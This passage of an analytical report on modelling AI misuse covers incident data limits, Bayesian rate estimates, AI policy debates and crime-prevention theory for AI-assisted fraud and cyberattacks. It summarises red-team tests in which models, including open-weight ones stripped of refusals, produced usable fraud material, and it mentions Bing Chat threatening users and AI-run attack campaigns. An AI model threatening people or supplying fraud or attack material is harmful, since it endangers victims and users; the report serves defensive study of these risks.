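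The main objection to the premise is that the database contains only offences that somebody noticed and a journalist reported, so the 22% is a share of reported harm. This matters less to an analyst studying how an offence works, because one well-documented case can prove that a method is feasible, however many others went unnoticed.

Some incident records have too little detail to show how an offence worked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the evidence behind risk models. It notes that historical data often shows that an incident happened but not which tools or AI abilities were involved.

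### Whether the distortions are small or known

Analysts can measure some distortions in incident data, such as the underreporting of common offences whose victims know they are victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. An analyst could compare that share with police or news records for the same countries to get a rough reporting rate.

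The case for replacing expert judgement with incident data is much weaker for other offences. Drug regulators have decades of experience with incomplete reports, yet according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports, the ones that doctors and patients choose to send in. Drug companies at least know roughly how many people take their products, whereas analysts of AI misuse often don't know even roughly how many attempts there are.

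Some evidence is missing because a company decided not to publish it. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to it. Although this was a malfunction rather than misuse, AI providers also choose which misuse cases to publish, and outsiders do not know what they leave out.

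The workshop participants also raised the problem that sources can differ greatly on how much damage an attack did. Jackson and colleagues add that public lists of software vulnerabilities usually omit AI's contribution, even when another source has confirmed it.

An analyst who doesn't know the exact reporting rate can check the conclusions across a range of rates, but somebody has to choose the range. Surveys can suggest one for consumer fraud, while for espionage it has to come from people who understand espionage. Correcting the record therefore still requires the expert judgement that incident data was supposed to replace.

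### Whether future misuse will resemble past misuse

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled existing cyberattack methods, and has not created new ones. Offenders also have little reason to abandon a method that works. How well past incidents predict future ones varies by offence, for example between fraud, a first-of-its-kind attack and a biological catastrophe.

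#### Common fraud

The assumption that future misuse will resemble past incidents holds best for common fraud. Next year's invoice fraudsters will probably still impersonate a supplier, hurry the clerk and move the money before the bank reacts. If the method changes, cases are frequent enough for an analyst to notice within a year or two.

The record is less useful for predicting scale, because easier preparation can make new groups of victims worth approaching, as Cisco Talos argues about sports clubs. It may also become less useful for measuring uplift. The baseline in SaferAI's cyber models comes largely from the years before attackers used AI widely. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become harder to find as offenders build AI into their work in ways that outsiders cannot see. They think reliable estimates of uplift may eventually require experiments with recruited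 participants. An analyst in 2030 might know the total loss from invoice fraud quite accurately but have little idea what it would have been without AI.

#### A first-of-its-kind attack

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to December 2025. By then, nobody had reported a cyberattack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish, although Anthropic had described the largely automated GTG-1002 campaign. By mid-November 2026, Miessler's ledger listed 25 attacks that AI had run on its own. The definitions may differ, and some of those attacks may have happened before they became public. Even so, a threat model built at the end of 2025 that included only recorded types of attack would have given this type a frequency of zero.

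The evidence contained warnings, including GTG-1002 and test results. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, an AI system working alone found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. An analyst could have considered this result alongside GTG-1002 and asked what would happen when the remaining human steps became unnecessary, but answering that requires judgement about something that has not happened yet.

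Experts also miss new attacks or doubt that they will work, as participants in the London workshop did with cyberattacks by systems that learn. The incident record quickly becomes more useful once a first case is public, because other offenders can copy the method and investigators know what to look for.

#### A rare catastrophe

Nobody has recorded a mass-casualty biological attack in which AI helped, so a model based only on incidents would not include one. Casper and colleagues compare relying on a clean record to the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch would complete nine safe flights about 39% of the time, so the good record was weak evidence of safety.

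A misuse scenario can be possible even if no incident has been recorded, and statistics can help establish how strongly the lack of incidents suggests that the risk is low. The usual objection to considering unprecedented disasters is that speculation has no natural limit, so an analyst who accepts one imagined catastrophe has no reason to reject the next. This is a fair warning against treating every scenario as equally likely, but it does not justify ruling out the unrecorded ones.

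### What silence proves

If events occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). The table gives this chance for four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release.

| True average rate | Chance of four years without an event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 67% |
| 0.25 a year | 37% |
| 0.5 a year | 14% |
| 0.75 a year | 5% |

By convention, statisticians treat a rate as compatible with the record if it would produce such a record at least 5% of the time. The chance of seeing no events in T years at a rate of r a year falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the highest compatible rate is about 3 ÷ T, which is known as the rule of three. By this standard, four years without an event rule out averages above about 0.75 a year, or three events every four years.

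Very few people believe that AI-assisted biological catastrophes occur at anything like that rate, because the laboratory work is difficult, the materials are hard to obtain and few people want to cause an epidemic. These are good reasons, but none of them is based on the four quiet years.

Counting user-years instead of years doesn't lower the limit. If a billion people used AI throughout the period, the record covers four billion user-years, and the limit is 0.75 events per billion user-years, which for a billion users is again 0.75 events a year.

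Researchers who review drug trials face the same problem when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions that also apply to misuse: how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

A lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence when the search for them was less thorough. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglary. If 99% of a town's residents report no burglary, burglary is at least rare, assuming they tell the truth. If only 10% report none and the rest do not answer, the evidence is much weaker. An epidemic would attract attention, though investigators might not learn that someone had caused it or that AI had helped. A failed attempt in a rented laboratory could easily go unnoticed. If investigators notice only 30% of such attempts, four years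 without a recorded attempt count as 1.2 years, and the upper limit on the rate of attempts rises from 0.75 to 2.5 a year.

The rule assumes a constant rate, but AI systems have improved greatly in four years. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by April 2025. If only models at that level matter, the relevant observation period is about 20 months, not four years. That raises the limit to about 1.8 events a year, even if investigators notice every event.

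The rule gives an upper limit and should not serve as an estimate. Drug researchers sometimes use it to estimate the frequency of a side effect that did not appear in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. A threat modeller who used 0.75 epidemics a year as an estimate would make the same mistake.

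### Whether experts do worse than the record

Experts have a mixed forecasting record, and incident data describe events that actually happened, but the data can replace expert judgement only on questions they cover. Extending the recent trend might well predict next year's total reported loss from invoice fraud better than a panel of experts would. Incident data don't show how many gangs try invoice fraud and fail. An analyst who leaves that number out of a threat model still implicitly assumes a value for it, which may be worse than an expert's rough estimate.

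Incident data and expert judgement also overlap more than the argument implies. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. The "historical" baselines in SaferAI's cyber models, in turn, contain judgement, because specialists reviewed and adjusted them. Any panel's estimates also draw on what its members have read about past incidents. If a panel and a database agree that voice-cloning scams are the main threat, that may only be because both drew on the same news reports.

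To test whether incident data or experts predict better, analysts could ask a panel to forecast next year's figures for several offences, extend the recorded trend for the same offences, and compare both with what happens. Jackson and colleagues also discuss backtesting, in which analysts run a model on past years to see whether it reproduces the known results. They expect this to be difficult even where data exists, because sources disagree about the damage. Panel members also already know what happened in past years, so forecasts made in advance are a fairer test.

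### Combining the two sources

Semkow (2023) studied what researchers can conclude when a detector registers no events. He found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, which relies on the data alone, and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian methods. Bayesian methods start with a prior, an estimate made before the new data, and adjust it as the data arrives.

Suppose a panel expects a certain kind of attack 0.5 times a year and gives its estimate the weight of two years of data. That is equivalent to seeing one attack in two years. If three more years pass without an attack, the combined experience is one attack in five years, so the new estimate is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 a year.

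If investigators would have noticed only 30% of attacks, the three quiet years count as 0.9 years. The estimate becomes 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.34 a year. The general formula is

new rate = (prior rate × prior weight in years + attacks noticed) ÷ (prior weight in years + share noticed × years observed)

This version assumes that the attacks occur independently at a constant rate and that the panel's uncertainty follows a gamma distribution. The table applies it to the same prior of 0.5 a year with two different weights.

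| What happened in three years | Prior worth 2 years | Prior worth 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, and investigators notice all attacks | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| No attack noticed, and investigators notice 30% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| One attack, and investigators notice all attacks | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| One attack noticed, and investigators notice 30% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

An estimate based only on the incident record would be zero after three years without a recorded attack, and it would jump to 0.33 after a single attack. The combined estimate changes less abruptly, and the formula shows the reasons for each change. A reader who thinks investigators notice 60% of attacks can replace the 30% with that figure and recalculate.

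Choosing the weight is the hardest part. An overconfident panel will ask for a weight of ten years when it should get two, and the incident record will then hardly affect the result. Analysts could base the weight on how accurate the panel's earlier forecasts were, or publish the results for several weights, as in the table. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to combine experimental, historical and expert data, but describe the principles for doing so as an open problem.

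The analyst also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Experts who give an estimate in 2026 already know that the last three years were quiet and have probably lowered their figures. Updating on those years again would make the estimate too low. The calculation is sound only if the prior predates those years or the experts can set aside what they know about them, which is difficult.

Incident data changes expert estimates little when the events are very rare. The median specialist in the 2025 biology survey put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. If that estimate is given the same weight as a record of one event in 67 years, three years without such an epidemic would lower it only to about 1.4%, and halving it would take 67 such years.

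Engineers have dealt with a similar problem by collecting data on smaller failures. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split a catastrophic reactor accident into many smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from that study but caution that such methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is much harder with general-purpose AI. A threat modeller can still split an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. AI providers see requests for help with dangerous pathogens far more often than anyone sees an attack, so a few years of data could noticeably change the estimate for that step.

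### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide how much evidence they need before restricting developers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

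There are good reasons for that position. A rule written for an imagined threat can miss the real one and still do harm. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that safeguards that stop models from answering hacking questions can hamper people who defend computer networks. Supporters of evidence-based policy also emphasise marginal risk, because restricting a chatbot may achieve very little if a search engine gives an offender the same help.

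Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence favours some risks over others, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on unprecedented harms. They add that industries have demanded more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking, later wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors on the other side had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that their article did not list these ties. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

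Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by prohibiting a release, and process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document a risk assessment. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

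Critics might call these requirements too burdensome, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. This reply is weaker for small companies and publishers of open-weight models, many of which have made no such promise. Another worry is that the information would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

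The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called on governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and legally protect independent testers. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should restrict a model before anyone has recorded the harm it might cause. People who insist on recorded harm must assume that the dangerous cases will resemble those already on record, or that early cases will be mild enough to learn from.

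The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists and other experts, describes the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who wait for proof may get it too late to act on it. The panel's examples of possible harm include novices using advanced AI for fraud, cyberattacks or the misuse of biotechnology.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse, without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not establish that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would show that it had. If the companies had waited for incidents, they would have released the models without the added protection.

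How long a government can reasonably wait for incident data before acting depends on how much it would learn and how much harm would occur in the meantime. If it waits a year before regulating chatbots to prevent invoice fraud, it will allow some avoidable losses, but it will also have many more cases to learn from and can tighten the rules afterwards. Waiting is harder to justify for an AI-assisted epidemic, because the government will probably learn nothing from each year without one, and the first case it can study may be the disaster it wanted to prevent.

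## Opportunity reduction: where a misuse operation can be stopped

A company can defend itself against invoice fraud without knowing how many gangs attempt it. If its clerk phones suppliers to confirm every new bank account, the calls will expose most false bills whether 200 gangs or 2,000 are sending them. A threat model can therefore help people decide where to act even if its totals are very uncertain, provided it describes the steps of the offence correctly.

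Criminologists call this approach opportunity reduction, or situational crime prevention, and Cornish developed crime scripts to support it. Its theory helps identify which steps are worth blocking, and research on ordinary crime provides evidence about what offenders do when their route is blocked.

### Offenders, targets and guardians

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* that most predatory crimes need a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. This idea, which they called the routine activity approach, let them explain a rise in crime without assuming that more people had become criminals. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter of a textbook on crime prevention, gives the example of the post-war West, where factories were making desirable goods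 that a thief could carry, and more homes were empty in the daytime because more women had jobs.

In invoice fraud, the offender reaches the target by email. The target is the clerk who can release the company's money, and the guardian may be a mail filter, a colleague who has to approve payments, or the bank. If Cisco Talos is right about small victims, AI has made sports clubs suitable targets, and a club with one volunteer treasurer has hardly any guardians.

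A weak guardian can still deter offenders who believe it is effective. The textbook chapter notes that dummy security cameras have sometimes deterred people as effectively as real ones. It also describes Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley's refinement that a willing offender needs the means to commit the crime. Locking up a ladder stops a burglar who needs one and has not brought his own, whatever he thinks of the risks. An AI system can also be a means of committing a crime, so a provider that withholds it may prevent an offence even if the offender still wants to commit it.

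### Effort, risk and reward

Ronald Clarke, the British criminologist who did most to develop situational prevention, worked with Cornish on a theory of how offenders choose. The theory assumes that offenders do not weigh every option and may want excitement more than money, but take some account of the effort, the risk and the likely reward. Slightly more effort or risk, or slightly less reward, will therefore put off people for whom the crime was barely worthwhile. Some clothes shops, for example, hang garments with the hooks facing alternate ways, so that a thief can still steal a coat but cannot grab an armful.

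In the earlier sports club example, a fraudster with AI made $18 per attempt on a club and $988 per attempt on a company. The table changes one figure at a time until the profit disappears, to show how small a change can be enough.

| Figure that changes | Club, asked for $1,500 | Company, asked for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, from $2 per attempt | $20 | $990 |
| Share of targets that pay, from 2% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
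| Laundering, from $500 per payment | $1,400 | $49,900 |

A safeguard that costs the fraudster another $18 of working time per email would make defrauding the club unprofitable, even if he eventually got the text he wanted. It would barely affect fraud against the company. The calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, which would make both less attractive, but it suggests that modest obstacles can undo much of what AI adds to low-value fraud.

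### Twenty-five techniques under five headings

Clarke sorted preventive measures into a table that he revised several times. An early version had 12 techniques for increasing effort, increasing risk and reducing reward. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, expanded the table to 25 techniques, five under each of five headings. They added a heading for provocations in response to Richard Wortley, who had argued that a situation can create the wish to offend as well as the chance.

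| Heading | Example from ordinary crime | Example from AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks | A model refuses to write a payment request in another firm's name |
| Increase the risks | Identity badges for taxi drivers | A provider verifies its customers' identities and reports fraud to the police |
| Reduce the rewards | Tags that stain stolen clothes with ink | A company keeps backups, so criminals who lock its files with AI-written malware have less to sell |
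| Reduce provocations | Leaving details of the method out of reports, to discourage imitation | The UK AI Security Institute gives its fraud-test prompts only to verified researchers |
| Remove excuses | Signs that read "Shoplifting is stealing" | An image app warns that making a nude picture of a classmate may be a crime |

Raising effort and risk fits AI misuse best because a provider can directly affect both. Reducing rewards also fits, although banks and potential victims are usually the ones who can do it. Reducing provocations mostly fits badly. Apart from discouraging imitation, its techniques include shorter queues and separate enclosures for rival football fans, and the frustration these relieve doesn't motivate a two-month invoice fraud. Ife and colleagues make the same point about complex ransomware, but add that a heated argument online can turn into harassment. Provocation might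 therefore matter when someone uses an image generator to humiliate a former partner.

Whether removing excuses works depends on the offender. Cornish and Clarke distinguish "predatory" offenders, who arrive ready to commit the crime, from "mundane" offenders, who have scruples that the situation can strengthen or weaken. A warning is unlikely to deter a professional fraudster, but it might stop a schoolboy who thinks of a fake nude as a joke, and there are many such schoolboys. The *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) found "little to no warning" in the systems it examined that a request could lead to misuse.

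### Three tests for an intervention point

An intervention point is a step in a crime script where someone can stop, slow or detect the offence. Three tests help distinguish good intervention points from steps that only seem important.

*Offenders need the step.* If some offenders succeed without it, blocking it will only push the others towards the method that avoids it. An analyst can test this by checking incident records of successful cases of one kind of fraud for any that skipped the step.

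An operation can be stopped at a step only if a particular organisation can interfere with that step and has some reason to. For example, fraudsters need to find out who a club's treasurer is, but search engines cannot sensibly hide every treasurer's name.

Offenders will get around an obstacle if another tool, supplier or method gives them nearly the same result. Logs from offenders' own machines are the best evidence of this because they can show a switch to another provider's model, as Talos's logs did in one case.

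Applied to Talos's script for business email compromise, the fake payment request from a superior, the tests give different answers at each step.

| Step | Do offenders need it? | Who controls it? | Is there a cheap substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the victim, the person to impersonate and the pretext | Yes, at least in outline | The AI provider, if the offender uses a hosted model | Yes: another model or, for a large target, work by hand |
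| Write the request | Yes | The AI provider, on the same condition | Yes: another model, or the offender's own writing |
| Send the request | Yes | The mail service | Often: a new address or server |
| Persuade the victim to pay | Yes | The victim | Not for this victim, though the offender can try others |
| Launder the money | Yes, if the offender is to profit | The banks | Sometimes: a bank with weaker checks |

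The victim's decision passes all three tests. A treasurer who phones the supposed sender on a number she already has can stop the fraud without working out whether AI wrote the message. But every organisation has to adopt the habit separately, and the small ones that AI has made worth attacking are probably the least likely to have done so.

A bank can protect thousands of customers with one change to its procedures, such as holding large first payments to an unfamiliar account for a day so that victims have time to notice the fraud. But Ife and colleagues report that criminals rely heavily on banks with poor security to handle fraudulent payments, so the measure works well only if most banks adopt it. Mail services have a similar difficulty. When one blocks a server for sending spam, the operator can change the server's address and carry on.

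The provider can stop many attempted frauds at once, though its steps may seem the weakest because the offender can write an email without AI. If a fraudster uses one account to research 5,000 clubs, closing it before he sends any messages stops the whole operation. Even if he starts again with another model, the provider can use what it learned to warn mail services and banks.

### Which stages cost attackers most

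Preventers can also look for the steps that offenders already find expensive. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, did this for cyberattacks at Google DeepMind. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which covered groups from over 20 countries. With the help of other attack records, they chose seven types of attack to represent the threat:

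- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

The selection favored attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so it is not evidence that AI helps with most attacks.

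The cost figures come from a separate exercise, in which ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion. For each stage of the Cyber Kill Chain, they estimated the days of work and the expenses for a Google specialist of average skill working without AI. A second specialist reviewed or commented on each set. The team valued a year's work at $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

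| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000, or $16,500 without SolarWinds |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

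Weaponisation and reconnaissance take more than half of the work of an attack. Both happen before the attacker touches the victim's network, and in Anthropic's records of banned accounts, attackers also used AI mostly for preparation. Rodriguez and colleagues note that tests of AI models have concentrated on exploiting software flaws, which on these figures is only a tenth of the work. Their own results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, come from an early 2025 model and don't show what current models can do.

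The shares also limit how much attackers can gain from cheaper preparation. If AI made weaponisation free, an attack with this average split would still cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. That is a large increase, but much smaller than readers might expect from the phrase "AI writes the malware".

The estimates have two weaknesses as a guide to prevention. The specialists assumed an attacker who already had the skills, so the figures leave out the main barrier for a beginner, who could not produce the malware however much they spent. The cost of a stage also doesn't show how easily it can be stopped. Exploitation costs the attacker little, yet a company that repairs the flaw in time stops the attack completely. An analyst should use the cost of a stage to judge how much AI could change, then apply the three tests to decide who should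 act.

The 13 attacks are also the wrong sample for studying fraud. Rodriguez and colleagues chose them for their catastrophic or potentially catastrophic effects, whereas an attempt to defraud a sports club costs a few dollars and involves no malware.

### What safeguards change

The evidence about the provider's steps is better for fraud. Mai's team at the UK AI Security Institute tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive, a form of business email compromise. It divided each offence into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, creating false identities and documents, contact and deception, avoiding detection, and expanding the operation. Police and policy specialists checked that the scenarios were realistic.

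The team ran each of 20,088 tests five times, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 6. An "actionability" score of 4 or more meant that the answer contained material a criminal could use immediately. A second score measured how far the answer went beyond what a web search would provide.

| | All 14 models | Two models stripped of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-use material or better | 5.6% | 22.5% |
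| Detailed guidance that is hard to find elsewhere | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The two models in the right-hand column are open-weight models that had been retrained to stop refusing. The left-hand column includes them, so the figures for the other twelve alone must be lower than those shown there. The choice of model affected the ready-to-use material more than the type of fraud or the offender's supposed skill did, and larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful. These results are good evidence that safeguards work against casual attempts. The safeguards did less to limit information, perhaps because much of it has legitimate uses.

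The two stripped models retained traces of their safety training. One supplied material for a fake dating profile but advised the user to be "authentic and honest". More than three-quarters of the two models' answers were not ready to use, so a fraudster who switches to them from safeguarded models will not necessarily get good help.

An offender can ask again, however. If each answer were independent, five requests would produce at least one usable answer 25% of the time with a 5.6% chance per answer, and 72% of the time with a 22.5% chance. Real answers to similar requests are not independent, so these figures only roughly indicate what share of offenders might get a usable answer.

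The team tested only low-effort attempts to get round the safeguards, and expects that skilled ones would obtain more. It also tested only text, although much reported AI fraud uses cloned voices and fake images. The comparison with a web search relies on specialists' judgement because nobody ran the searches. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The tests measured what the models produced, not whether it would have deceived anyone, so they are evidence only about the script's preparation steps.

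Of the three offences, the models gave the most help with impersonating an executive. This offence is hard for a provider to recognise because a request to draft an urgent message about a payment looks like ordinary office work, while a request for help breaking into an account is more conspicuous.

### What offenders do when someone blocks their route

The usual objection to opportunity reduction is that offenders go elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and the textbook chapter lists six forms: offenders may change the place, time, target, technique or type of crime, or new offenders may replace them.

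*Displacement*, Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies, found less displacement than critics had assumed. In 22 of the studies, researchers looked for displacement and found none. The other 33 reported some, but it was usually limited, and none reported that the whole problem had moved. Offenders who did switch tended to choose whatever took the least effort, such as another time or a similar target nearby, and seldom took up a different kind of crime.

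*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational projects. Many of these looked for several forms of displacement, so they provided more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%, meaning that conditions improved beyond the places or targets the project covered. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

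Diffusion happens partly because offenders don't know how far a measure extends. Hesseling describes a bus company in northern England that put real or dummy cameras on five buses and publicised them, with visits to local schools. Vandalism fell across the whole fleet of 80. Something similar may happen when a provider announces that it has banned criminals' accounts. Members of the criminal forums that Dupont and colleagues studied worried that AI companies were watching them, and that worry could deter people from using even services that nobody monitors.

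These reviews give some reason for optimism, but two cases in the textbook chapter show how much the results depend on coverage. From 1971 all new cars in England had steering locks. In London, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total went from 917 to 918. Thefts might have risen without the locks, but the figures suggest that many thieves switched to older cars.

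The other case is suicide, which criminologists study because it shows how opportunity affects even a very serious decision. Between 1958 and 1977, British households changed from toxic coal gas to natural gas. Suicides by gas almost disappeared and total suicides fell substantially, so most people who would have used gas did not turn to another method. The change reached every household, whereas the locks protected only new cars. Hesseling noticed that most of the studies that found no displacement also evaluated measures covering a whole neighbourhood, city or country.

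### When the substitute is a download

Like the steering locks, safeguards on hosted models cover only part of the supply. An offender can turn to an open-weight model that someone has already stripped of its safeguards.

An invented example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose an email fraud has five steps: getting a convincing text, delivering it, persuading the treasurer, getting the payment approved and laundering the money. The chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one, are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These are much higher than a real fraudster could expect, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

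| Situation | Text | Delivery | Persuasion | Approval | Laundering | Whole fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Provider's safeguards, no substitute | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| Provider's safeguards, offender uses an open-weight model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Banks halve the chance of laundering | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 7.6% |
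| Safeguards, open-weight model and banks together | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 5.7% |

With the substitute available, the safeguards prevent only one in four frauds that would otherwise succeed. An analyst who ignored the substitute would expect them to prevent seven in eight. The banks reduce their step by half, a much smaller change than the provider made, but they prevent more fraud because the fraudster cannot download a substitute for a bank account.

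Not every offender will switch, and if half of them do, the success rate is about 6.6%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* lists three conditions that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternative, and an alternative close at hand. It adds that people who offend for money are especially likely to look for another source of money. An established fraud gang meets all three conditions. A pupil who has lost access to an app that makes fake nudes probably does not, since he would have to learn to run an image model on his own computer.

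Evidence from burglary and car theft may also understate displacement among online offenders. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets and escape routes, whereas Ife and colleagues describe moving a criminal operation online as effectively "free". The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

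The same problem affects the record of AI misuse. In the example, a provider whose safeguards drove every fraudster to an open-weight model would see misuse vanish from its logs, while the number of successful frauds fell by only a quarter. Its figures would be accurate but would describe only the part of the problem that it can see. The textbook chapter gives the correct sum:

net effect = crimes prevented directly + diffusion of benefits − displacement

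Nobody can yet calculate the last term for AI misuse because incident records often omit the model's name. Until more records include it, an analyst can only publish the estimate with and without a substitute, as in the table.

A safeguard's value also changes over time. Ekblom compares crime prevention to an arms race in which each side adapts to the other. Thieves learned to defeat steering locks, for example, and had more trouble with electronic immobilisers. If open-weight models improve until the first step again succeeds with probability 0.8, the provider's safeguards will no longer reduce this fraud. They may still have been worthwhile if banks and mail services used the delay to strengthen the later steps.

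### Determined state groups

Opportunity reduction works mainly on people for whom the offence is only just worthwhile, and state intelligence services hardly fit that description. Their staff are paid whether or not an attack succeeds and rarely risk arrest, and their superiors may want only one particular target. An average weaponisation cost of $206,700 would discourage most small gangs, but a state can easily pay it. A safeguard that keeps weaponisation expensive therefore does little to stop states, but it helps prevent smaller groups from doing what only states could do before.

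Measures on the victim's side are more useful against a state because they work whoever the attacker is. Repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, and good backups limit the damage from any destructive attack. Such measures also force attackers towards methods that fail more often. After London post offices installed security screens, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Hesseling reports that some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen, which was less likely to succeed.

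Defenders may only be able to delay a state group, and the delay may be short against one like the suspected Russian group whose AI agents rebuilt malware after it was detected. The analyst should assume that a safeguard reduces the number of targets a state group can attack in a year but barely changes its chance of success against its most important target.

### Harms where one success is too many

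A bank can judge a new measure by counting frauds before and after introducing it, but nobody can do that for an engineered epidemic. Reducing the chance of success may also leave an unacceptable risk. Suppose ten groups a year attempted such an attack, each with the 15% chance of success from the fraud example. At least one would succeed in 81% of years. If safeguards cut each group's chance to 1.9%, at least one would still succeed in 17% of years.

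Real attempts are presumably far rarer and far less likely to succeed, but the arithmetic still supports having several barriers controlled by different people. The specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed in 2025 thought that stronger AI safeguards, combined with compulsory screening by sellers of synthetic genetic material, would cut the risk of a major epidemic by about two-thirds.

Screening does well on the three tests. Someone without a laboratory's stocks has to obtain the material, a seller controls the sale, and no open-weight model can supply the material. The main weakness is displacement to another place, since a buyer could turn to a seller in a country without the law. As with the gas supply, the measure would need to cover nearly everyone.

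Effort matters for people who want mass casualties too, as it did when the gas supply changed, because a plan that demands more skill, money and time gives them more chances to fail, give up or attract attention. Some critics doubt that such people respond to effort or risk at all, and the threat of prison may well mean nothing to them. Ife and colleagues mention a version of the five headings that criminologists have adapted for terrorism, which covers terrorists' targets, tools and weapons, and the conditions that make an attack easier.

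### The cost to everyone else

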